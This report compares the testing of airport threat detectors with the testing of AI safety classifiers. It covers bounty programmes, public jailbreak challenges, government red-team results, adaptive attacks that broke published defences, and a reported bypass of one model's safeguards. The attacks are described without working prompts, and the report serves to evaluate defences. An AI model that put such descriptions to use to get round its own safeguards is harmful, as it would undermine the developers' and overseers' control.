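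This is an inference from experiments on searching images. Caruso and colleagues mention computer-aided detection and AI cues among the factors that can alter the low-prevalence effect, but they did not measure either in their analysis. Officers also get information from pat-downs and bag searches that an image does not provide.

Over-reliance matters most at checkpoints where officers still see every image. Suppose software flags 90% of weapons, and officers find every flagged weapon and, when they search carefully, 80% of the rest. Together they miss 2% of weapons (0.10 × 0.20). If officers come to trust the software and find only 30% of the weapons it has not flagged, the miss rate rises to 7%. If they stop looking at unflagged images, it rises to 10%. The software's detection rate is 90% in all three cases, so testing the software alone would not reveal the difference.

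### Three detection rates

Discussions of airport screening often confuse three detection rates:

- The certified rate is how often the machine alarmed on the listed threats in the laboratory, in the tested configuration.
- The in-service rate is how often an installed machine alarms on such threats, after wear, repairs and changes in what passengers pack.
- The checkpoint rate is how often the machine, the officers and the procedures together stop a threat.

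Suppose a machine has a certified rate of 0.90 and performs just as well at the airport. Officers correctly resolve 60% of true alarms, meaning that they find the threat, and they wrongly clear the other 40%. If they find nothing without an alarm, the checkpoint rate is 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. Now suppose that poor maintenance reduces the in-service rate to 0.80:

| | Machine as certified | Machine in decline |
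|---|---|---|
| Certified rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| In-service rate | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| True alarms that officers resolve correctly | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Checkpoint rate | 0.54 | 0.48 |

In the first case, the checkpoint misses 46% of threats, although the machine misses only 10%. Raising the machine's detection rate from 90% to 99% would raise the checkpoint's rate only from 54% to 59%, whereas training officers to resolve 80% of true alarms would raise it to 72%. Officers may also find some threats without an alarm. If they found 20% of those the machine missed, the checkpoint's detection rate in the first case would be 56%.

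Covert tests are an inefficient way to discover that a machine has declined, because they measure the checkpoint rate. Testers would need about 1,100 attempts in each year to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in that rate from 0.54 to 0.48 between one year and the next. Testing the machine separately would take far fewer attempts, because its fall from 0.90 to 0.80 is larger and officers' mistakes do not obscure it. But testing only the machine would not detect a harmful change in procedure, such as the one the 2025 shoes-on audit reportedly found.

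Researchers sometimes mix up these rates too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* says that radiologists miss up to 30% of their targets and baggage screeners up to 95%, citing the leaked 2015 results for the second figure. But that figure is a miss rate for whole checkpoints, so it cannot show how often officers overlook a threat in an X-ray image of a bag.

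## How have attackers adapted, and how long do standards take to follow?

A detector can work exactly as it did in certification and still miss a bomb that its standard never covered. Between 2001 and 2017, terrorists kept changing where they hid bombs meant for airliners, and governments responded with new rules and machines.

### Plots and countermeasures since 2001

| Date | Category | Official response |
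|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | Shoes | More shoe checks at first, and compulsory removal in the US from August 2006 |
| August 2006 | Liquids | An immediate ban on most liquids in the cabin, which gave way within months to a limit on container size |
| December 2009 | Clothing | Faster installation of body scanners |
| October 2010 | Air cargo | A halt to cargo from Yemen and, later, US screening of all cargo on incoming passenger flights |
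| February 2016 and March 2017 | Electronic devices | A temporary ban, from March 2017, on larger devices in the cabin on some flights to the US and UK |

The March 2017 entry was a warning rather than an attack. According to the GAO, US intelligence agencies confirmed that month that terrorist organisations could hide explosives in personal electronics.

Airport detectors found none of these bombs. Passengers and crew overpowered the attackers in 2001 and 2009. Police arrested the 2006 plotters before they reached an airport, and a tip from Saudi intelligence led officials to the cargo bombs in 2010. The 2016 bomb exploded on an airliner that had just left Mogadishu. It killed the bomber, but the aircraft landed safely.

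Many people conclude from this sequence that attackers learn what airports check and switch to something else. The change from clothing to cargo fits that explanation best. Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen was behind both plots, and US airports were installing body scanners during the ten months between them.

The liquids plot fits less well. Shoe removal became compulsory in the United States in the same month that police broke up the plot, so that rule cannot have driven the plotters from shoes to liquids, although the looser checks before it might have. Liquids were also not a new idea, as terrorists had planned to use them against airliners over the Pacific in 1995. Similarly, the Lockerbie bomb was in an electronic device 27 years before the Mogadishu bomb. In 2012, when body scanners were already common at large US airports, US officials said they had foiled another plot by the Yemeni group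 that again involved clothing.

Some of these attackers may instead have been opportunistic, using whatever they could build on whatever route seemed open, without reacting to the latest countermeasure. A run of different methods can also arise by chance. If attackers picked one of ten equally likely categories at random each time, five plots in a row would all differ about 30% of the time. The result also depends on how the categories are defined, since counting shoes as clothing would produce a repeat in 2009. Five cases are too few to determine whether the attackers were adapting to countermeasures or being opportunistic.

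### Metal detectors and hijackings

US airports began screening every passenger in early 1973. Hijackings had been common enough for a statistical test, and researchers have compared the number of attacks before and after the change.

The best-known study is by Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*. The two economists counted several types of transnational terrorist attack in each quarter from 1968 to 1988, and evaluated six policies, including metal detectors. They combined vector autoregression, which predicts several series of numbers from their own and each other's past values, with a test for sudden changes. A simple model of this kind is

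*y*ₜ = *c* + *A*₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *A*ₖ*y*ₜ₋ₖ + *bD*ₜ + *e*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ lists the number of attacks of each type in quarter *t*, and *c* is a constant for each type. The *A* terms describe how attacks of one type tend to follow earlier attacks of the same or other types. *D*ₜ is 0 before the policy begins and 1 afterwards, so *b* is the estimated change in the number of attacks of each type when the policy began. *e*ₜ is the variation that the other terms don't account for. If *b* is negative for hijackings and positive for kidnappings, this suggests that attackers switched from hijackings to kidnappings.

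Enders and Sandler found that after airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other hostage attacks, such as kidnappings, increased. They also found that stronger embassy defences reduced the seizure of buildings with hostages inside, but increased assassinations. As a beneficial side effect, attacks on diplomats fell after the metal detectors arrived. Criminologists have likewise found that protecting one target from ordinary crime sometimes reduces crime against others.

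Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, explain that a hijacker might turn to kidnapping because both can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and wide publicity. They add that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings, so the switch may have made terrorism deadlier. Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, after terrorists had found ways around the metal detectors.

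Enders found a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complex attacks, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. A systematic review, *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies* (Lum, Kennedy and Sherley, 2006), gives this some support. The reviewers searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven with even moderately rigorous evaluations, five of which concerned airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates the evidence for crime policies, reports pooled results of about 6.3 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds in each period. When the reviewers combined the two, the overall change was not statistically significant.

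This is compatible with complete substitution but does not prove it, because a real reduction could be too small for the data to detect. The five studies are also not independent of one another, because they all examine the security measures of the early 1970s and four of them use data from between 1968 and 1988.

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, separated hijackers by motive and analysed the time between successive attempts for 828 hijackings before 1986. After February 1973, the rate of new attempts on flights from US airports fell by about 80%, allowing for the other factors in their model. The chance of such an attempt succeeding fell from 30% to 5%.

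Across all countries, the rate of non-terrorist hijackings fell by 63%, which was statistically significant, and the rate of terrorist hijackings fell by 47%, which was not. Dugan and colleagues concluded that the policies had deterred only the non-terrorists. But their sample had just 123 terrorist cases, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in the terrorist rate runs from a 76% fall to a 17% rise. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, and Dugan and colleagues call the support for it weak.

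Hijackers' motives still matter for the substitution argument, because many hijackers in this period only wanted to get to Cuba. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler count the forced diversion of a US flight to Cuba as terrorism if the hijacker had a political purpose, including asylum. But someone who only wants to reach Cuba has little reason to kidnap a diplomat instead. If metal detectors stopped such people, the fall in hijackings was partly a real gain, and some of the rise in kidnappings must have had another cause.

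It is also hard to credit metal detectors alone for the fall in hijackings, because several anti-hijacking measures began in January and February 1973 and Dugan and colleagues could not separate their effects. In an earlier study that they summarise, the economist William Landes estimated that without mandatory screening and a higher risk of arrest, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 than the 11 that took place.

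All this is good evidence that visible screening can prevent attacks, and reasonable evidence that some attackers switch to other kinds of attack. It is little help in judging whether attackers who are still determined to bomb aircraft will study a particular detector. Studying it would probably help them. Academic researchers who tested a body scanner of their own found it weaker against informed attackers than against naive ones.

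### From an approved standard to the airport

Governments can change a rule much faster than they can change a machine. They banned liquids from the cabin within a day of the arrests in August 2006. The TSA approved a detection standard for bottled-liquid scanners that December, and those scanners still met only that standard in 2019.

For the standards that the GAO reviewed, new technology took two to seven years to reach airports. In August 2019, all the equipment that the TSA had fully deployed met standards approved between 2006 and 2012:

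| Equipment | Approval of the standard it met | Later standards not yet fully deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Bottled-liquid scanners | 2006 | 2012 and 2017 |
| Explosives detection systems | 2010 | 2012, 2014 and 2018 |
| X-ray machines for carry-on bags | 2010 | 2012 and 2014 |
| Body scanners | 2010 or 2012 | Two from 2016 |
| Trace detectors | 2012 | Two or three |

Body scanners show how long it can take to put a new standard into use. The TSA approved a standard in January 2012. In October 2014 it began installing machines that met the standard, and it finished in September 2017. Even then, these machines made up only 213 of its 949 body scanners, and the other 736 met the 2010 standard. No manufacturer had been able to build a scanner that met either of the 2016 standards.

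Equipment that meets an older detection standard does not always fall far short of the newer one. Officials told the GAO that bottled-liquid scanners already had most of the capabilities in the 2017 standard, which the TSA had written mainly to match its standards for other equipment. But the two-to-seven-year figure can understate the delay. The TSA approved a standard for explosives detection systems in April 2014 and expected to finish updating the fleet in September 2023, more than nine years later. The figure also excludes the time scientists spend analysing a threat before the TSA approves a standard.

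The five plots between December 2001 and February 2016 were three and a half years apart on average. With delays of two to seven years, a machine designed in response to one plot might well arrive after the next one. Attackers can copy each other faster than that. Dugan and colleagues cite a study of US hijackings from 1968 to 1972, which found that each successful hijacking for ransom inspired an average of two more attempts, with a median delay of 44 days.

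### Why it takes so long

Officials told the GAO that some standards are impossible to meet with existing technology and require further research. Manufacturers also work at different speeds. For one trace-detector standard, one company's new software took four years to reach airports and another's took seven.

Testing adds to the delay. In Federal News Network's *Explosive discussion with the Transportation Security Lab's Jason Stairs*, Stairs, a manager at the laboratory, describes a cycle that can take years: his staff test a machine, tell the company where it falls short and test it again after more development. When intelligence reveals a new threat, the laboratory has to retest machines it has already certified. Stairs says the quantity a trace detector must find has stayed the same, but the list of explosives keeps growing. Unfinished tests also delayed the EU's chemical-detection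 requirement.

The TSA also skips some standards deliberately. It never deployed the 2012 standard for explosives detection systems because it moved the resources to the 2014 one. Skipping a standard can bring airports better machines sooner, but they keep their old ones in the meantime.

Buying a machine is only part of the cost. In 2018 the TSA estimated that checkpoint CT scanners would cost about $805 million through 2026. Purchases made up 38% of the estimate, deployment 22%, maintenance 22%, and testing and other costs the rest. Airports also need room for the equipment, so when the TSA sent 141 body scanners to smaller airports in 2017, it chose airports that had the space.

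That deployment followed intelligence about a possible threat, poor covert test results and an analysis showing weaker screening at smaller airports, all from around 2014. So even a known gap that existing machines could help close remained for about three years. TSA officials say they treat every airport as a possible way into the system for a terrorist. If they are right, an attacker who knows which airports still lack a new machine can choose one of those, so much of the machine's benefit comes only once every airport has it.

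### Checkpoint CT in 2025 and 2026

The TSA plans to replace its two-dimensional checkpoint X-ray machines with 2,263 more capable systems, most of them CT scanners. According to the GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), it had installed 1,011 of them by September 2025, or about 45%. Two years earlier, it had installed 771.

At that pace, the TSA would need about another ten years. But the programme's funding halved from $70.4 million in fiscal year 2023 to about $35.2 million in 2024 and 2025, and officials said this could delay completion from 2043 to 2044. Such dates are plausible given the price of the scanners. In April 2023 the TSA ordered 59 for $42.9 million, or about $727,000 each. At that price, $35.2 million a year buys 48 scanners annually, and the TSA still had 1,144 to acquire.

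US airlines want the work done sooner. A4A's *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026), from the trade association Airlines for America, says the schedule is "strictly based on funding levels", that government shutdowns have delayed it further, and that with enough money the TSA could finish by fiscal year 2029. It gives current completion dates of 2049 for CT and 2042 for machines that check passengers' identity documents, but seems to have swapped them. AAAE's *Hearing Report*, published by the American Association of Airport Executives after a January 2026 hearing, gives 2042 for CT, which is much closer to the GAO's dates.

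More money may be coming, since the TSA has requested more than $390 million for screening systems in its 2027 budget, although this would also pay for equipment other than CT scanners (Airport Industry-News, *TSA sets out $11.7bn budget request for 2027 to facilitate technology upgrades*).

Money would help less where the technology is missing. Defense Daily's *TSA Plans To Spend Nearly $400 Million On Body Scanners* describes tests of next-generation body scanners from several companies and spending planned through fiscal year 2026. It is still unclear whether any body scanner meets the 2016 standards, ten years after the TSA approved them.

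### Attempts to shorten the delay

The quickest improvement is usually new software for a machine an airport already has. In 2024 the TSA told Congress that it had updated the detection algorithm on nearly 1,000 body scanners. Officials considered buying a new generation of checkpoint CT scanners but decided that this would be slow and expensive, since the capabilities they wanted required only software upgrades. Smiths Detection's Level 2AB software runs on the company's CT scanners, so airports with suitable models may not need new ones.

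However, software can't recover information that the sensor never collected, and updates still have to be developed and tested. The trace-detector update took four to seven years, even though it changed only software.

A bigger change would be an open architecture, in which parts from different companies work together through shared technical standards. Airports now mostly depend on a scanner's manufacturer for its detection software. The scanner could instead send its images in a common format to another company's algorithm. If a new explosive appeared, several companies could work on detecting it at once, and the TSA could install the best algorithm without replacing the scanner. SeeTrue's software for the Analogic scanner is an early example of such a pairing.

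The TSA plans to use this approach for its next generation of checkpoint scanners, which it expects to be able to buy from around fiscal year 2029. Officials told the GAO that the agency and manufacturers would need years to develop the standards and infrastructure.

An open architecture could also lengthen the testing queue. By December 2023 the TSA had qualified 11 checkpoint systems. If five companies each supplied an algorithm for all 11, there would be 55 combinations to certify, and every new version of one algorithm would require up to 11 more tests. Running the algorithms on stored scans, as ECAC's centres do, would make the testing more manageable.

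Connecting machines to each other can also create security problems. In August 2024, testers finished evaluating a system that lets officers view images from other lanes or from a remote location. They judged it effective but not resilient, and recommended testing it further against cyberattacks.

Some politicians would rather change who buys the machines. At the January 2026 hearing, Carlos Gimenez, who chairs the House subcommittee on transportation security, praised the European model, in which airports buy their own equipment. AAAE reports that he considers this model more agile and plans to introduce a bill. The TSA already accepts donations, and about 151 of the 1,119 scanners it had acquired by September 2025 were donated.

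Letting airports pay for scanners that already meet a standard could speed up their deployment. But European airports can't buy uncertified scanners, and in July 2026 ECAC had still not listed an explosives detection system that met standard 3.2.

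## How are AI safety classifiers tested, and how do they fare against attackers who adapt?

Replacing an airport's scanners takes years, but an AI company can retrain a safety classifier in weeks. Attackers can also adapt faster, because anyone with an account can try a jailbreak, read the reply and send a better one a minute later. Developers therefore try to find out before release how well a classifier will withstand persistent attackers.

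### Where the classifier sits

A developer can place a classifier at three points around a model. An input classifier reads the user's request before the model answers. An output classifier reads the answer while the model is writing it, and can cut it off partway. A third kind uses the model's internal signals. For every token (a word or part of a word) it processes, a language model computes thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation *a* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

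score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

Training adjusts the weights and the constant *b* until harmful exchanges get high scores and harmless ones get low scores. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

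When a classifier checks an answer as it is generated, one odd word could trigger a false alarm and cut off a harmless reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens.

Classifiers are only one of several safeguards. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, describes five practices: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and testing it before release.

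### How developers test them

The easiest test uses fixed sets of prompts, so the developer can repeat it after every change. The developer runs known jailbreaks through the system and counts how many get harmful answers, then runs ordinary conversations and counts the wrongful refusals. The two counts correspond to a detector's miss rate and probability of false alarm.

Automated attacks go further, because software generates new prompts and may use the system's responses to improve them. Developers also pay red teams, and some run bounty programmes that reward anyone who finds a weakness. Governments have testers too, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

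Human testers mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. They usually report how long it took an attacker to break the system and how much harmful information the attacker got out of it, rather than rates.

Testers also have to decide whether an answer is harmful enough to count as a successful attack. Anthropic's researchers first asked a model without safeguards each forbidden question and listed the key points in its answers. Another model then counted how many of those points appeared in the answer a red teamer obtained. In most of the tests below, an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's.

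### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, which had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain school chemistry but may not help someone acquire restricted chemicals.

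The researchers used a model without safety training to write requests and answers covering every category on the list. They made more examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and they used another model to generate further attacks. The training data also included harmless questions and answers so that the classifiers would learn the boundary between harmless and harmful content. To cover a new danger, the researchers can change the rules and generate new data.

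The researchers tested a prototype through a two-month bounty programme. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for using a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, which may have inflated it.

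None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at half the detail of an unguarded model, but none answered more than five when the researchers required the same detail. One report had seemed to succeed completely because of a fault in the software around the classifiers, which a test of the classifiers alone would have missed.

By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours of red teaming is compatible with a true rate of about one every 1,600 hours. This estimate is rough because red teamers learn as they go.

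Many of the best reports also owed their scores to weaknesses in the grading. Sharma and colleagues think these answers were often much less useful than an unguarded model's. They note that attackers "tend to target a system's weakest component", and in this test that seems to have been the grading. This suggests that the classifiers did somewhat better than the scores imply. But participants also spent some of those hours trying to beat the grader, while a real attacker would have spent them trying to beat the classifiers.

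The software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal itself, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because, it argues, a novice needs reliable help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their most successful red teamer. For a process with ten steps, the chance of detailed answers to all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. An attacker who already knows most of the process, or can look some of it up, may need help with only one or two steps, so a partial jailbreak could be enough.

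The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai. That rate was too high for a commercial product, so the bounty result applies to a configuration that Anthropic did not intend to deploy.

The researchers then built a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it on about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts:

| | Claude alone | Claude with classifiers |
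|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 86% | 4.4% |
| Extra refusals of ordinary users | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing | – | 23.7% |

The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and the difference was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so the people most affected would include students and chemists.

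### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude for a week. The test had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and participants had to pass one level to reach the next. Anthropic (2025) counted 339 people who passed at least the first level. They held more than 300,000 conversations with the system and spent about 3,700 hours on it.

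Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The results of the bounty programme and the challenge are consistent, although the programme found no universal jailbreak and the challenge found at least one in fewer hours. If attackers found a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, they would still find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The challenge also used different questions, and its system presumably refused far fewer requests.

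Anthropic pointed out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could have updated them and investigated users who kept triggering them. On the other hand, the challenge lasted only seven days, and the system broke so near the end that a developer who stopped the test after five days would have reported a perfect result.

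### The 2026 successor

Further testing by Anthropic found two general kinds of attack that the first classifiers handled badly, partly because the output classifier assessed each answer without the request that prompted it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried an "exchange classifier", which assesses the request and answer together. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they looked for ways to use it less often.

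In the final version, described in January 2026, a probe checks every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The pair works well partly because their errors overlap less than those of two separate classifiers, which is what a second layer of security needs. (The researchers had chosen the best weights for such pairs on the same jailbreaks they used to measure the benefit, which tends to flatter the result, though equal weights did almost as well.)

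Red teamers attacked each version along the way. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that answered more than five of eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Refusals in real traffic | Computing cost, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
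| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its classifiers add roughly 1% to the computing for one of the company's large models, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The improvement in robustness is less certain because the last row is based on a single vulnerability. If the final system were no better than the first, a result at least this good would occur about 15% of the time. The rows also differ because the researchers changed the questions and payments partway through, and the classifiers guarded different versions of Claude. The final system is probably more robust, since it corrects a known weakness and also did better on stored jailbreaks, but the red-team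 figures alone do not establish this.

Anthropic also says that the rate of wrongful refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% comes from the small 2025 sample. When Cunningham and colleagues ran a first-generation design on real traffic, it refused 0.073% of it, and the drop from that rate to 0.05% is only about a third.

Results for the third system in the table depended on who tested it. Participants in the bounty programme found no attack that got the system to answer every question in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. For the final system, Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreak in about 1,736 hours of testing, but they do not describe a comparable attempt by outside experts.

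### Why fixed prompt sets overstate robustness

Testing a classifier on a fixed set of prompts measures how well it stops existing attacks, most of which were written against other systems. But a real attacker changes a blocked prompt and tries again, and needs to succeed only once before using the same method on other questions.

The 2025 classifiers let through 4.4% of the prompts in the test set. If an attacker drew 50 prompts at random from that set and the attempts were independent, the attacker would have an 89% chance of at least one success. This calculation leaves out what the attacker would learn from each failure.

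Training can make the problem worse if it covers the attack styles in the test set, because a good score may then show only that the classifier has memorized them. Sharma and colleagues guarded against this by reserving for testing 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from their training data, including some entirely new ones. This is much better than reusing the training attacks, but the researchers still chose the attempts, and nobody adapted them to the finished classifier.

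The score also depends heavily on how the researchers assemble the set of prompts. On the machine-generated prompts, Claude without classifiers gave harmful answers 86% of the time. On a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, an earlier version of Claude did so only about 14% of the time. Rates this different can come from much the same safety training. The main reason for the gap is probably that the researchers had removed from the first set any prompt that failed even on a model without safeguards. In the second set, many red teamers had changed their questions so much that a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the prompts.

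*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for the majority were near zero.

### How long government testers need

UK AISI's red team attacks AI systems and records how much expert time it needs to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given.

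The time needed to jailbreak the best-defended systems has increased sharply. The report compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

This is real progress, but the comparison covers only two systems and one subject, biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gave an example in which getting help with biological misuse took five hours and getting other harmful content took ten minutes. Davies, who leads the red team, also reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users of open-weight models can switch off a separate classifier.

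In a public competition, more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Across models, scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes the differences in robustness mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

Two results from 2026 suggest that the best defences can still be broken within a day or so. In February, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and obtained hacking advice in about six hours. Hacking used to be less well protected than biology, so six hours may even be an improvement. Automation makes such times harder to interpret, because once software does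 most of the searching, an expert's hours are a weaker measure of the resources an attack requires.

Government testers also help fix the flaws they find. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, one universal jailbreak the testers found led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. UK AISI says its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

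### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so its classifiers concentrate on hacking. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. Anthropic said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, although it suspected that no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant. If Anthropic's account of the testing is right, Fable 5 was the first system UK AISI had tested without finding a universal jailbreak.

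Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic suspended access to both. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way past the safeguards, which they used to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had also set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a "safety margin", and it believed that the Amazon technique had got past the blocks only on requests within this margin, and not on dangerous ones.

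Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier in less than three weeks, and says it blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested both versions and, according to Anthropic, agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The 99% is again a result for a known attack. It shows that Anthropic closed the gap Amazon found, but provides little evidence about gaps nobody has reported.

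Shortly after the launch, a security researcher publicly claimed to have got past Fable 5's controls, and Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not bypassed the classifiers (Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*). The dispute was partly about what counts as breaking a classifier. To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic drafted a five-step severity scale with its partners. The scale is based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover.

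A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide gets the lowest rating, whatever the classifier was supposed to block. The rating is a sensible way to decide what to repair first, but a poor measure of how well the classifier works. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model finds a famous software flaw. The rating would have been higher in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, and would be zero today. The count of serious jailbreaks can therefore fall simply because rival models have become more capable.

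Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its model back on sale. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) provides some independent support. It describes a July test that estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300.

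### Is testing harder than it was for image classifiers?

Before language models became the main concern, researchers spent a decade attacking programs that recognise objects in images. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the problem of defending models against attack was already hard then and is now harder to define, solve and evaluate.

In the standard image problem, the attacker could change each pixel's brightness by a small amount, such as 8 steps on a scale of 255, and succeeded if the program then gave the wrong label. Everybody could agree on whether that had happened. A computer could also search efficiently for something close to the worst case, because researchers could calculate how each pixel affected the program's error and change all the pixels in the most damaging direction.

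None of this applies neatly to jailbreaks. People disagree about which answers are harmful, and non-experts may be unable to tell whether a set of instructions would work. An attacker can write anything, so there is no natural limit like the 8 steps. Text also changes in jumps from one word to another, which makes a gradual search for the worst prompt inefficient. Rando and colleagues wrote that human experts still found better attacks than software did. So when a search fails, the tester can't tell whether the classifier is strong or the search was weak.

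Using another model as the judge creates further errors. Such judges sometimes count a harmless answer as a successful attack because the model did not refuse. If the judge resembles the classifier, both may miss the same harmful answers, giving the classifier a nearly perfect score. Companies also change their systems without announcing it, so outsiders often can't repeat a test on the same version.

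Two of the four researchers behind this argument work at Anthropic, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry. UK AISI's figures are compatible with the researchers' conclusion that the field is making no progress, because a company can make its system take 40 times more work to break without anyone knowing how strong it is against the best possible attack. UK AISI's work in February 2026 shows that automated attacks have improved since Rando and colleagues first wrote, which may make part of the testing problem easier.

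### "Certified" robustness

Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers use "certified" differently from government agencies. An agency certifies a detector based on tests with a sample of threats. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a classifier will give the same answer for every input within a defined distance of a given one, including inputs that nobody has tested.

One well-known method, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, is called randomised smoothing. The program adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ*, and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would get that answer, then no change to the image smaller than

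*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and *R* is a distance, calculated by squaring the change to every pixel value, adding up the squares and taking the square root. In practice, the program estimates *p* from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

With *σ* = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, *R* is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. A change of 0.58 spread evenly over all of them alters each value by only 0.0015, less than half a step on the 255-step scale. The usual attack of 8 steps per value is about 20 times as large, so the guarantee does not cover it.

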